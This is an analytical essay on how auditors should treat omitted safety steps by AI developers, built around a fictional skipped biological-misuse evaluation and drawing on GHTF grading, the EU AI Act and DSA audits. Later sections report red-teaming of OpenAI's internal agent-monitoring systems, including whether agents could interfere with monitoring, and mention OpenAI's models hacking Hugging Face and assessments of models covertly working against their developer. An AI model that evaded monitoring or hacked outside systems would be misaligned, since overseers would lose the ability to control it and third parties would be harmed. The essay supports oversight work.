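The first four rows below are GHTF's own examples, and the last applies the scheme to the fictional developer.

| Finding | Impact | Repeat | Procedure absent | Nonconforming release | Grade |
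|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record of one quarterly management review | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No quality policy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| No evidence of design validation; device shipped to five customers | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| No requirement for design verification; unverified changes released; second such finding | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 (capped) |
| Biological-misuse evaluation not run on the released model | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

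This scheme applies to AI only by analogy, because its scores are tied to clauses of ISO 13485. Someone would have to decide which requirements for AI developers directly influence safety. The calculation is still useful because the auditor has to make each judgement separately.

The choice between direct and indirect impact affects the grade most. GHTF describes a manufacturer that missed an annual revalidation of a moulding process, which its own procedure required. ISO 13485 did not require annual revalidation, the process had not changed and there was no apparent safety issue, so the finding started at 1. The fictional developer also broke its own rule, but it had changed the model since the last test and the missing test concerned a severe risk, so a starting grade of 3 is more appropriate.

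The fictional developer gets no point for an absent procedure because its framework clearly requires the evaluation. A developer with no written requirement for the evaluation could score higher for the same release. This scoring is reasonable if lacking a procedure makes further lapses likely, but it gives no weight to the fictional developer's decision to ignore a rule it knew about.

The point for release depends on whether an untested model counts as nonconforming. GHTF's validation example supports adding the point, because the auditor had evidence only that the manufacturer had shipped the device without evidence of validation, not that the device was defective. The point would not apply if the developer had released the model under a concession (a documented exception) with adequate technical and scientific justification. That justification would need to include good evidence that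 the extra training could not have improved the model's knowledge of biology. Without the point, the grade would be 3.

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), in which one audit serves regulators in several countries, uses a modified version. MDSAP's *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system* (2021) add a point for an absent procedure only if the manufacturer also failed to carry out the requirement properly. If several requirements apply, auditors under the guidelines should choose the one that produces the highest grade and prefer a requirement to do something over a requirement to document it. An auditor of the fictional developer would therefore cite the missing evaluation, which starts at 3, rather than the missing report, which might start at 1.

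MDSAP treats the release of a nonconforming device as analogous to a major nonconformity under ISO, and treats direct-impact findings as more likely to be major when they raise significant doubt about process control or the product. The skipped evaluation is therefore serious under both schemes.

Fixing the omission later does not lower the grade, although a successful appeal can. If the developer ran the evaluation the day after the audit and the result was reassuring, the finding would still be a 4. This is sensible because the grade describes how the developer controlled the release, which the late result does not change.

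The numerical grades are less objective than they look. Winter (2018), a US Food and Drug Administration official, reported in the presentation *Workshop* that users liked the scheme's transparency, consistency and predictability. But auditors differed over whether a procedure that lacked detail counted as absent, and over whether they could grade on a suspected release of a nonconforming device or had to demonstrate it. The numerical grades also sometimes disagreed with the major and minor grades. The disagreement over suspected releases would matter a great deal for AI, because a skipped evaluation usually leaves the auditor suspecting a defect but unable to demonstrate one.

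### Formal failings and dangerous systems under the AI Act

The EU AI Act does not sort omissions into major and minor. Its enforcement rules treat missing formalities separately from risk.

Article 83 covers formal non-compliance by providers of high-risk systems. The failings it lists include a missing CE marking (the mark by which a provider declares that a product meets EU requirements), a missing or incorrect declaration of conformity, a missing registration in the EU database, and unavailable technical documentation. A national market surveillance authority that finds one of these must require the provider to fix it. The authority does not have to show that the omission made the system less safe, so the Act's approach to this short list is roughly the one RvA wanted for management systems.

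Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, an authority with sufficient reason to suspect that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority can require corrective action, withdrawal or recall. Under Article 82, if a high-risk system meets all the Act's requirements but still presents a risk, the authority must require the company responsible to remove the risk. A certification auditor has no equivalent power, because a nonconformity always involves an unmet requirement.

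If a provider of software that sorts job applicants' CVs forgets to register it, the authority can act under Article 83 on that omission alone, even if the provider tested the software thoroughly. Failing to test whether the software unfairly rejects women is probably more harmful, but it is much harder to establish. Article 83 does not list this omission, so if the provider has completed every formality, including making the technical documentation available, the authority would have to examine the substance of that documentation or find reason to suspect a risk under Article 79.

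## Would the outcome have been different?

Accounting firms that check companies against legal or voluntary requirements give a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. They ask whether an omission is material, meaning important enough to change that conclusion or its readers' decisions, and do not usually grade each omission as major or minor.

Many of these firms work under ISAE 3000, the general international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial statements. Under ISAE 3000, an omission is material if one could reasonably expect it, alone or together with other omissions, to influence the decisions of the people the report is for.

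Suppose the fictional developer states that it followed its safety framework for its latest release, and an auditor reports on that statement to the board and to a government department that may buy the model. Both would probably want to know that nobody ran the biological-misuse evaluation on the released version, so the omission is material even if the model turns out to be harmless. One late report would probably not change either reader's decision, but a dozen might.

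### The EU's rules for platform audits

The EU's rules for audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA), set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), have their own version of materiality. The DSA requires very large online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. It is a law about online platforms, not AI, but it covers the recommender systems that choose what users see, and the audit rules also mention chat functions based on large language models.

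The regulation defines the materiality threshold as the point beyond which deviations or misstatements, "individually or aggregated", would reasonably affect the audit's findings, conclusions and opinions. A misstatement can be an omission, deliberate or not, from the information that the company gives the auditor. The regulation does not define "deviation", but the word naturally covers a required step that the company never carried out, such as the fictional developer's skipped evaluation. If the developer also presented the checkpoint report as a report on the released model, that would be a misstatement.

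The auditor has to set the threshold for each obligation before testing anything, and the report must state it in numbers or in words. An auditor who set it afterwards could choose one that the client happened to meet. For each obligation, the auditor then reaches one of three conclusions:

- **Positive:** the company complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the company complied, but the auditor has remarks on the benchmarks the company uses to judge its own compliance, or recommends improvements that have no substantive effect on the conclusion.
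- **Negative:** the company did not comply.

The comments in a "positive with comments" grade should not concern compliance itself, so the grade does not mean partial compliance. If a company broke an obligation for only part of the year, the auditor must document that period in the report.

One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, regardless of materiality or how many obligations the company met. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that all but one of the 19 audits in the first year, 2024, included negative conclusions. Readers learn little from an overall result that almost every company receives, so they need the conclusions on individual obligations.

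### Materiality in published audits

Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) describes what the accounting firm EY found at several Google services. For the obligations below, EY required a control to work for at least 95% of the audited year and the error rate to be no more than 5%. EY also took into account any "other material qualitative variance".

| What was missing | Extent | Conclusion |
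|---|---|---|
| Information on how to challenge a decision about reported content (Maps, Play and Shopping) | 2 of 30 cases | Negative |
| Prompt handling of reports from trusted flaggers, which are officially recognised reporters of illegal content (Maps, Play and Shopping) | 1 of 4 reports | Negative |
| The same (YouTube) | 3 of 10 reports | Negative |
| A button for reporting illegal e-books and audiobooks in the Android Play Store app | Some users, for five months | Positive with comments |
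| The word "recency" in the terms describing how Google Maps recommends content | One parameter, described only in general terms | Positive with comments |

Two failures in 30 is an error rate of 6.7%, while one failure would have been 3.3% and within the threshold. A service with a true error rate of 3% would fail at least twice in a sample of 30 about 23% of the time, so a small sample can make the result unreliable even when the threshold is precise.

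EY did not apply the numbers mechanically. The missing Play Store button affected some users for much more than 5% of the year, but they could still report illegal content through other apps and a web form. EY apparently judged that these alternatives met the obligation.

A percentage threshold suits a task that a platform performs thousands of times, but it suits safety evaluations poorly. If a developer released 20 models in a year and evaluated all but one, its error rate would be 5%, which does not exceed EY's threshold, even if the model it skipped was by far the most capable. An auditor of AI developers should set the threshold for such an evaluation in words, such as "any release without a safety evaluation".

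FTI Consulting's audit of the social network X found that assessments of AI systems were missing. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, at least once a year. According to X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), X finished its first assessment late, but FTI considered it compliant and advised X to manage the next one better. FTI was stricter about X's failure to fully assess the risks of each of its recommender systems and of its policy of leaving borderline posts up while limiting their reach.

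FTI concluded that X had failed its duties to consider certain sources of risk and to mitigate the risks it found. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) reviewed all 19 first-year audits and found that no other auditor gave a negative conclusion on systemic risk. Most auditors checked whether the company had a documented process and whether its paperwork was in order.

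FTI's leniency about the deadline is defensible for an annual assessment, because a company can still use a late one to reduce its risks. An assessment due before a launch is different, because a late one cannot protect the people who have already used the product.

X replaced FTI with another firm, BDO, the following year. In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), BDO wrote for many obligations that "no materiality has been applied", which, read literally, means that any deviation counts. Yet BDO gave a positive conclusion with no recommendations on X's duty to explain its content moderation in its terms, after writing that X had "partially complied" with it. The wording may be a drafting error, but the EU rules allow a positive conclusion only if the company complied. BDO gave no conclusion on X's risk assessment because the Commission was already investigating it.

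Platforms must also assess risks before they launch any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks, and auditors must check whether the company correctly identified such functions. Albert found that in at least three first-year audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, the auditors instead recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out these assessments. They did not suggest that any particular launch should have had one, which would have required them to decide what counts as a critical impact. Their caution is understandable given the lack of benchmarks, but readers of those audits could not tell whether an assessment was missing.

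The European Commission has since taken up this issue. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*, it is separately investigating whether X properly assessed and mitigated risks from Grok, X's built-in chatbot, such as manipulated sexual images, and whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before deploying Grok's functions. Ferrari (2025) reported in *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA* that Google submitted such an assessment for AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, before their EU launch. If X sent no assessment before deploying Grok's functions, it broke its duty to do so, even if the assessment would not have changed the launch.

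### Three tests for an omission

An assessor can judge an omission by how it affected the result or the risk, or by whether the omitted step was required. Most assessment systems use more than one of these tests.

| Test | Question | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome test | Would the result have been different without the omission? | Negligence claims in court; materiality, but only for the audit's conclusion and its readers' decisions |
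| Risk test | Did the omission raise the chance of a bad result? | Major nonconformities that rest on significant doubt; GHTF's scores for medical devices; Article 79 of the EU AI Act |
| Rule test | Was the step required, whatever its effect? | Any nonconformity, before grading; Article 83 of the EU AI Act; the duty under California's SB 53 to follow a published framework; the DSA duty to assess risks before a launch |

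An auditor of the fictional developer could find the omission material without believing that the evaluation would have stopped the release. The omission is material if the auditor can no longer conclude that the developer followed its framework. The White House accord does not specify any of the three tests, so each company's auditor will have to choose which one to use.

### What the skipped evaluation was worth

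An example with assumed numbers shows how much the three tests can differ. Suppose the fictional developer's model has a 5% chance of being over the danger threshold, meaning that it could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. The evaluation flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. When it flags a model, the developer stops the release 90% of the time. The table applies these rates to 2,000 similar releases.

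| | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 1,900 |
| Flagged by the evaluation | 80 | 190 |
| Stopped | 72 | 171 |
| Released | 28 | 1,729 |

Without the evaluation, the developer would release all 100 dangerous models instead of 28. For a single model, omitting the evaluation raises the chance of an unsafe release from 1.4% to 5%, an increase of 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points.

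A passing result is also informative. Of the 2,000 models, 1,730 would pass, and 20 of those would be dangerous. A pass therefore cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 1.2%. By skipping the evaluation, the developer lost this reassurance as well as the chance to stop the release.

The table also shows why a developer might be tempted to skip the evaluation, which would stop more than twice as many safe models as dangerous ones. Further testing could clear many of the safe models, but that would take time.

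The calculation so far ignores the fact that the developer evaluated the checkpoint and it passed. Suppose instead that the 5% was the chance that the checkpoint was dangerous before testing. Passing the evaluation lowered that chance to about 1.2%. The answer then depends on how likely it was that the later weeks of training turned a safe checkpoint into a dangerous model.

| Chance that further training made a safe checkpoint dangerous | Chance that the released model is dangerous | Added by skipping the second evaluation |
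|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 0.8 points |
| 1% | 2.1% | 1.5 points |
| 4% | 5.1% | 3.7 points |
| 10% | 11.0% | 7.9 points |

If the further training could not have affected the model's knowledge of biology, the omission mattered much less than in the first calculation. It may have made no difference, because running the same evaluation on a nearly identical model would probably repeat any mistake from the first run. However, even a 4% chance that the training made the model dangerous is enough to cancel the benefit of the checkpoint's pass. At 10%, skipping the evaluation was more than twice as risky as in the first calculation.

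The auditor should therefore find out how far below the threshold the checkpoint scored and what the later training consisted of. A very low score followed by a few weeks of training on customer-service conversations would support the developer's case, while a score just below the threshold followed by training on scientific papers would count heavily against it.

### Choosing between the tests

The outcome test is the right one for compensation, because a company should not have to pay for harm that would have happened anyway. It also avoids punishing companies for omissions that made no difference, as when a certifier's client left topics out of its management review but had handled them in a different department.

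This question is a seriously flawed test for auditors because a developer that skips an evaluation can nearly always say afterwards that the model would have passed. Under the first set of assumptions, that claim would be true 86.5% of the time, and the auditor could rarely disprove it in a particular case. But if auditors accepted it for all 2,000 releases, the public would receive 72 dangerous models that the evaluation would have stopped.

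The developer's excuse becomes much weaker once someone establishes that the model is dangerous, because there is then a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) that the evaluation would have prevented the release. The outcome test can therefore work well in a lawsuit after an accident, but an audit is supposed to prevent the accident.

An AI developer normally keeps a copy of the model it released, so the missing evaluation can often be run later. The result would be good evidence of what the evaluation would have found at the time. An outsider should run it, because the developer's staff would have a reason not to test the model very hard. If the evaluation finds no problems, that might still show only that the developer was lucky.

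The risk test deals with luck better because it is based on the risk the developer took when it released the model. It can also account for how bad the harm would be. An extra 3.6 points of risk matters far more for biological weapons than for rude replies to customers.

Its main weakness is its numbers, because nobody has a reliable record from which to calculate how often such evaluations miss a dangerous model, and much of the relevant evidence comes from the developer. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to produce similar estimates with the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts revises its forecasts, but used language models as the experts. The panel estimated a 68% chance that aggregated test scores miss a model's real capabilities, with a standard deviation of only 5 points over ten runs. The method is therefore repeatable,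 but all ten runs could share the same error.

The risk test can also lead to a lighter finding for a developer that chose a worse evaluation. If the fictional developer's evaluation detected only 20% of dangerous models, skipping it would add just 0.9 points of risk.

The rule test avoids these problems because the auditor needs only the requirement and evidence that the developer did not meet it. It is especially fair when the developer wrote the requirement. It also prevents the developer from gaining anything from the missing result.

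The disadvantage of a rule test is that it treats trivial and serious omissions alike. Under the DSA, the overall audit opinion would be negative for a service that left appeal information out of two notices, and it was negative for X, which had not fully assessed the risks of its recommender systems. A rule test alone would also add to the incentive to make vague commitments.

Auditors should use the rule test to decide whether there is a finding and the risk test to decide how serious it is. The fictional developer would then receive a finding without any argument about the 5%. It could use its evidence about the checkpoint to argue that the finding was less serious, but not to have it withdrawn.

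### A missing piece of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument whose top claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on evidence. Barrett and colleagues examine one whose top claim is that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They use Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and testing how much confidence to place in them.

Reviewers using this method look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument. If a defeater shows that a claim is wrong, the claim counts as false. If it shows only that the argument does not establish the claim, the claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, up to the top one. A claim also remains unsupported if the reviewers cannot settle the doubt.

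In its safety case, the fictional developer might claim that the released model cannot give serious help with biological weapons, and cite the checkpoint evaluation. A reviewer would object that the evaluation covered a different version of the model. Until the developer answers that objection, its top claim is unsupported, although nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. This resembles the rule test, where the missing evidence also matters whatever it would have shown.

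Assurance 2.0 also offers two ways to calculate confidence in the top claim. The product method multiplies the confidence in each component, assuming the components are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubt about each component and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives a cautious lower limit. Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to a small part of the cyber case with seven components. Each component needed about 99.3% confidence for overall confidence to reach 95%. Even a small gap in the evidence can therefore bring a safety case below its target.

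Suppose the fictional developer's case also has seven components: six with 99.3% confidence each, and the claim about biological weapons. A clean evaluation of the released model would raise confidence in that claim from the original 95% to 98.8%, and the product method would give about 95% overall. Without any evaluation, confidence in the claim would stay at 95%, and the overall figure would be about 91%.

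The developer could not use the fall of four points to excuse the omission, even if a fall that small looks tolerable. Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers must establish that the argument is sound before they calculate anything. A safety case also needs evidence for its claims, and the 95% is only an assumption about the model. Skipping one evaluation might also be a reason to doubt the figures for the other six components, especially if the same team produced them under the same deadline.

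The calculation is also flawed because the developer could raise the overall figure to about 96% by deleting the claim about biological weapons from its safety case, which would remove a source of doubt. Barrett and colleagues recognise that more thorough cases tend to get lower scores for this reason. An assessor should therefore check that the case covers every risk in the developer's framework before considering the score.

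Missing evidence weakens a claim less when other evidence independently supports it. If outside biologists had tested the released model by a different method and found that it gave no serious help, the developer would still have broken its framework, but it could have used their results as some support for its claim that the model was safe.

The developer might instead ask its managers to accept the gap as a residual doubt, a remaining uncertainty that the case acknowledges. Assurance 2.0 permits this only after explicitly assessing the severity and likelihood of the harm, and residual doubts are supposed to be minor. A possible biological weapon is not minor, and the developer would struggle to estimate the likelihood without the evaluation it skipped. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar difficulty for developers who have to assess the risk of new kinds of cyberattack that nobody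 has yet foreseen.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that findings lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. If the developer had applied the same rule to its own evaluations, it could have marked the checkpoint report as valid only until further training. The report would then have lapsed weeks before the release, leaving a visible gap in the safety case while the developer still had time to repeat the evaluation. The condition would need careful wording. If every small update cancelled the result, staff would have to repeat evaluations constantly, but an exception for "minor" training would let the developer argue that several weeks of training were minor.

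## Getting at evidence the developer holds

The fictional developer holds the evaluation report, training logs and release record that an auditor would need to show that the omission occurred. An outsider has only the published account of the model's safety testing and access to the model through the same interface as any customer.

Almost all the evidence of what staff did before a release is in the developer's own files, messages and computer systems, or in its employees' memories, with a few exceptions such as the records of a contractor who ran some of the tests. Testing the model today cannot show whether anyone tested it before release. An outsider might find that it gives no serious help with biological weapons and still not know that the developer skipped that evaluation.

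Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. A reviewer could leak a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or the company's security details or release plans. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though the count was not limited to reviewers. They recommend precautions used in other sensitive industries, such as recording every file a reviewer opens, keeping documents in a supervised reading room and giving each reviewer access only to what their role requires. A developer that can take these precautions has a much weaker case for withholding a document altogether.

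### Four tiers of sources

Homewood and colleagues sort the sources a reviewer could use into four tiers. The table adds the omissions each tier is likely to reveal or miss.

| Tier | Examples | Can reveal | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, published system cards, signed management statements, interviews with executives | A required role or committee that does not exist | A step that staff skipped |
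| Procedural | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails, request tickets | A missing procedure, report or approval | A step that staff recorded but did not carry out properly |
| Operational | Staff interviews, internal messages, meetings, walkthroughs | A step that exists on paper but that staff routinely skip | Anything staff do not know or will not discuss |
| Technical | Evaluation results, system logs, monitoring tools, the reviewer's own tests | A test on the wrong version, or a monitor that is switched off | Who approved an exception, and why |

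A reviewer who used only structural sources might find that the fictional developer's organisation chart lists a head of biological safety and that its board minutes record the evaluations as complete. Neither would raise suspicion. The minimal review that Homewood and colleagues describe uses only structural sources, so it would probably miss the skipped evaluation unless the system card mentioned the checkpoint.

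The procedural sources would show the omission. The evaluation report identifies the version that staff tested, and a reviewer who compares it with the release ticket will see that the public received a different version. However, these sources depend on staff writing things down, and Homewood and colleagues warn that employees who expect a review may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record.

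Interviews and walkthroughs could show whether the lapse was a habit. An engineer might explain in an interview that the team always tests the last checkpoint because the final version arrives the day before launch. In a walkthrough, the reviewer follows one piece of work from start to finish and notes each step and who was responsible for it, which makes it harder for staff to describe the official procedure instead of the real one. Employees also sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior managers.

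Technical sources are the best evidence of which version staff tested and when, because computer systems usually record both automatically, but they are also among the hardest to obtain. Homewood and colleagues rate the confidentiality of system logs and evaluation results as high, and that of organisation charts and signed statements as low. The evidence that is easiest to share is therefore generally the least useful for finding omissions. Internal reports are an exception, because they can describe the results of experiments but their confidentiality is also rated low. A developer would therefore have little excuse for refusing to show an auditor the evaluation report.

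### Signed statements and how to check them

Auditors often ask managers to sign written representations, which confirm the managers' responsibilities, what the company did and other facts. Under ISAE 3000, these statements are necessary evidence but are not enough on their own. But they make a named person responsible for a claim, and that person may check it more carefully before signing.

Statements signed by a developer's managers are the weakest evidence that a required step took place. The manager who signs often knows only what staff have reported, and the company benefits if the auditor believes the statement.

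A manager's signed statement that staff ran an evaluation can be weak evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an 80% chance that staff ran it. The manager would sign 99% of the time if they had, and 70% of the time if they had not, usually because the manager had misunderstood what staff did. The signature would raise the auditor's confidence only to 85%. Suppose also that the evaluation system's logs would contain a matching entry 95% of the time if staff had run the evaluation, and 2% of the time if they had not. Finding that entry would raise the auditor's confidence from 80% to 99.5%.

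If a manager at the fictional developer signed a statement that staff had evaluated the final version before release, an auditor could check it in five steps:

1. Take the released model's unique identifier from the release record.
2. Search the evaluation system's logs for a run with the same identifier and a date before the release.
3. Find the ticket that requested the run and the email that approved its result.
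4. Interview the person who ran it, without their manager, and ask them to demonstrate how.
5. Repeat part of the evaluation on a saved copy of the model and compare the results.

In the fictional case, the second step would fail because the only run in the logs has the checkpoint's identifier. The auditor should still carry out the third and fourth steps in case staff ran the evaluation on a separate system. Sources are more useful when they come from different people or systems. An approval email adds little to a report if both rely on the same engineer's summary.

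The last step is replication. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, assessors usually repeat only selected results, such as those that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. Even then the results can differ slightly, because models do not always give the same answer twice.

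Replication often exposes mistakes in how the developer ran a test. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reading the test's design would not expose them. But a successful replication cannot prove that the developer ran the original test on time, so the auditor still needs dated records. If the fictional developer had invented a reassuring report on the final model and the model was harmless, the auditor's results would match the invented ones.

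### Degrees of access to the model

At the lowest level of access, query-only, an assessor can send prompts and read the answers, as customers do. This can be enough to show that a model is dangerous, but it is much less useful for showing that one is safe. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may not know how, or it may know but have a safeguard that someone could remove.

An assessor can distinguish these explanations more easily with a version of the model that has no safeguards, or with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. With access to the weights, the assessor can also train the model further to bring out a hidden ability, and study its internal workings directly. Assessors may also need the training data, code and test records, which are not part of the model.

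Homewood and colleagues say that more technical information would let reviewers scrutinise the development process better and make their reviews more credible. They cite Casper and colleagues (2024), who made the case for deeper access.

Developers now share much more than they once did. OpenAI has let outsiders evaluate early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further in early 2026. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought, and to a wide range of non-public information, including how it monitors the AI it uses internally.

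Deeper access to a model does not necessarily help an assessor detect omissions. An assessor with a complete copy of the fictional developer's weights could run the missing evaluation and find out whether the model was dangerous, but the weights contain no record of what the developer tested. A few pages of release records would be more useful for a compliance review.

### What EU law allows

The EU AI Act gives some assessors a legal right to evidence. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines a provider's technical documentation and, where relevant, must be given full access to the training, validation and testing data sets. This access is limited to what the body needs and can be remote. The body may also require more evidence or further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's.

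The notified body can get access to the model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking conformity and found them insufficient. It must also make a reasoned request and show that it needs the access to assess conformity. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies.

This order works better for finding omissions than for finding dangerous abilities. The notified body should be able to spot a missing test or an undocumented data set from the documentation, so it may never need the weights. The greater weakness is that the rules cover few systems. For example, no notified body will examine the training data of a recruitment tool or a credit scorer.

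For general-purpose models, the powers belong to the European Commission and its AI Office. Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation a provider must keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider that falsely claimed to have tested a model would therefore take a greater risk than a developer that made the same claim to an auditor it had hired.

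Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the provider's information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means.

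If the fictional developer sold its model in Europe, Article 91 would be better for finding the omission, because the AI Office could use it to request the evaluation report and the records of which version staff had tested. Article 92 would help the office find out how much the omission mattered.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI let two outsiders test the system it uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company, though no law entitled them to this access. One was an employee of METR and the other of Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. They wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could in principle interfere with the monitoring.

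*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two assessors could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and the monitors' configuration. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. This gave them evidence from at least three of the four tiers, far more than a minimal compliance review would use. They found several weaknesses that OpenAI had not known about and described them in a 61-page internal report.

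OpenAI also closely controlled how the assessors worked and what they could publish. According to a Reuters story published by CNA, OpenAI staff accompanied the assessors on site, and the assessors worked on company devices that never left the premises. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more transparency in future.

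OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using. Neither organisation had verified the fixes, so the public has only OpenAI's word that they were made. A certifier could not accept a company's word alone that it had corrected a major nonconformity.

The exercise also covered the monitoring only as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring while the assessors worked, so their findings may no longer describe it accurately.

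Another investigation shows that assessors need time as well as access. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit examined OpenAI's records of the incident. They had only two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The researchers had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. An assessor in that position could fail to read a record that reveals an omission, despite having access to it.

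### The November agreements

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four. OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

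The terms in the table come from OpenAI and the assessors, partly as quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish some |
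| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring depends on agreeing its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | About six weeks; cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Assessors may see unreleased models, checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs, but they still have far less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees.

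Apollo can freely discuss its work only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee told Apollo that the company had skipped a required test, and Apollo could not find the gap in the records, it would need OpenAI to confirm an omission that OpenAI might prefer to keep quiet. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because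 a finding is unfavourable. These rights should at least let readers learn that something is missing, which the summer's terms did not guarantee.

A more basic limitation, as thezvi points out, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. If the fictional developer had hired the same four assessors on the same terms, they could all have done excellent work without asking whether anyone had run the biological-misuse evaluation on the final model. Transluce's follow-up, planned for early 2027, would come closer to checking this because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

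A dispute over scope began within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale had warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

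Apollo had announced that it would examine training, evaluations and internal use. If Meinke is right, most of that plan is in doubt. It is too early to know, but the dispute shows why an agreement should name the models and records an assessor can see, rather than refer to "selected models" and let the developer choose them.

### The dismissed employees

In early October, between the summer pilot and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators.

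Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied, and called the firings "pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

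OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes in full. They said that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had disclosed in an open letter. They denied that the dismissals were about raising safety concerns, and said that many OpenAI researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations.

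Neither side has published enough evidence to settle why OpenAI dismissed the three employees. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make other employees less open with future assessors. Employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute about sensitive information and outside evaluators, but they do not know exactly what the three did, so anyone unsure of the rules has a reason to tell an assessor as little as possible.

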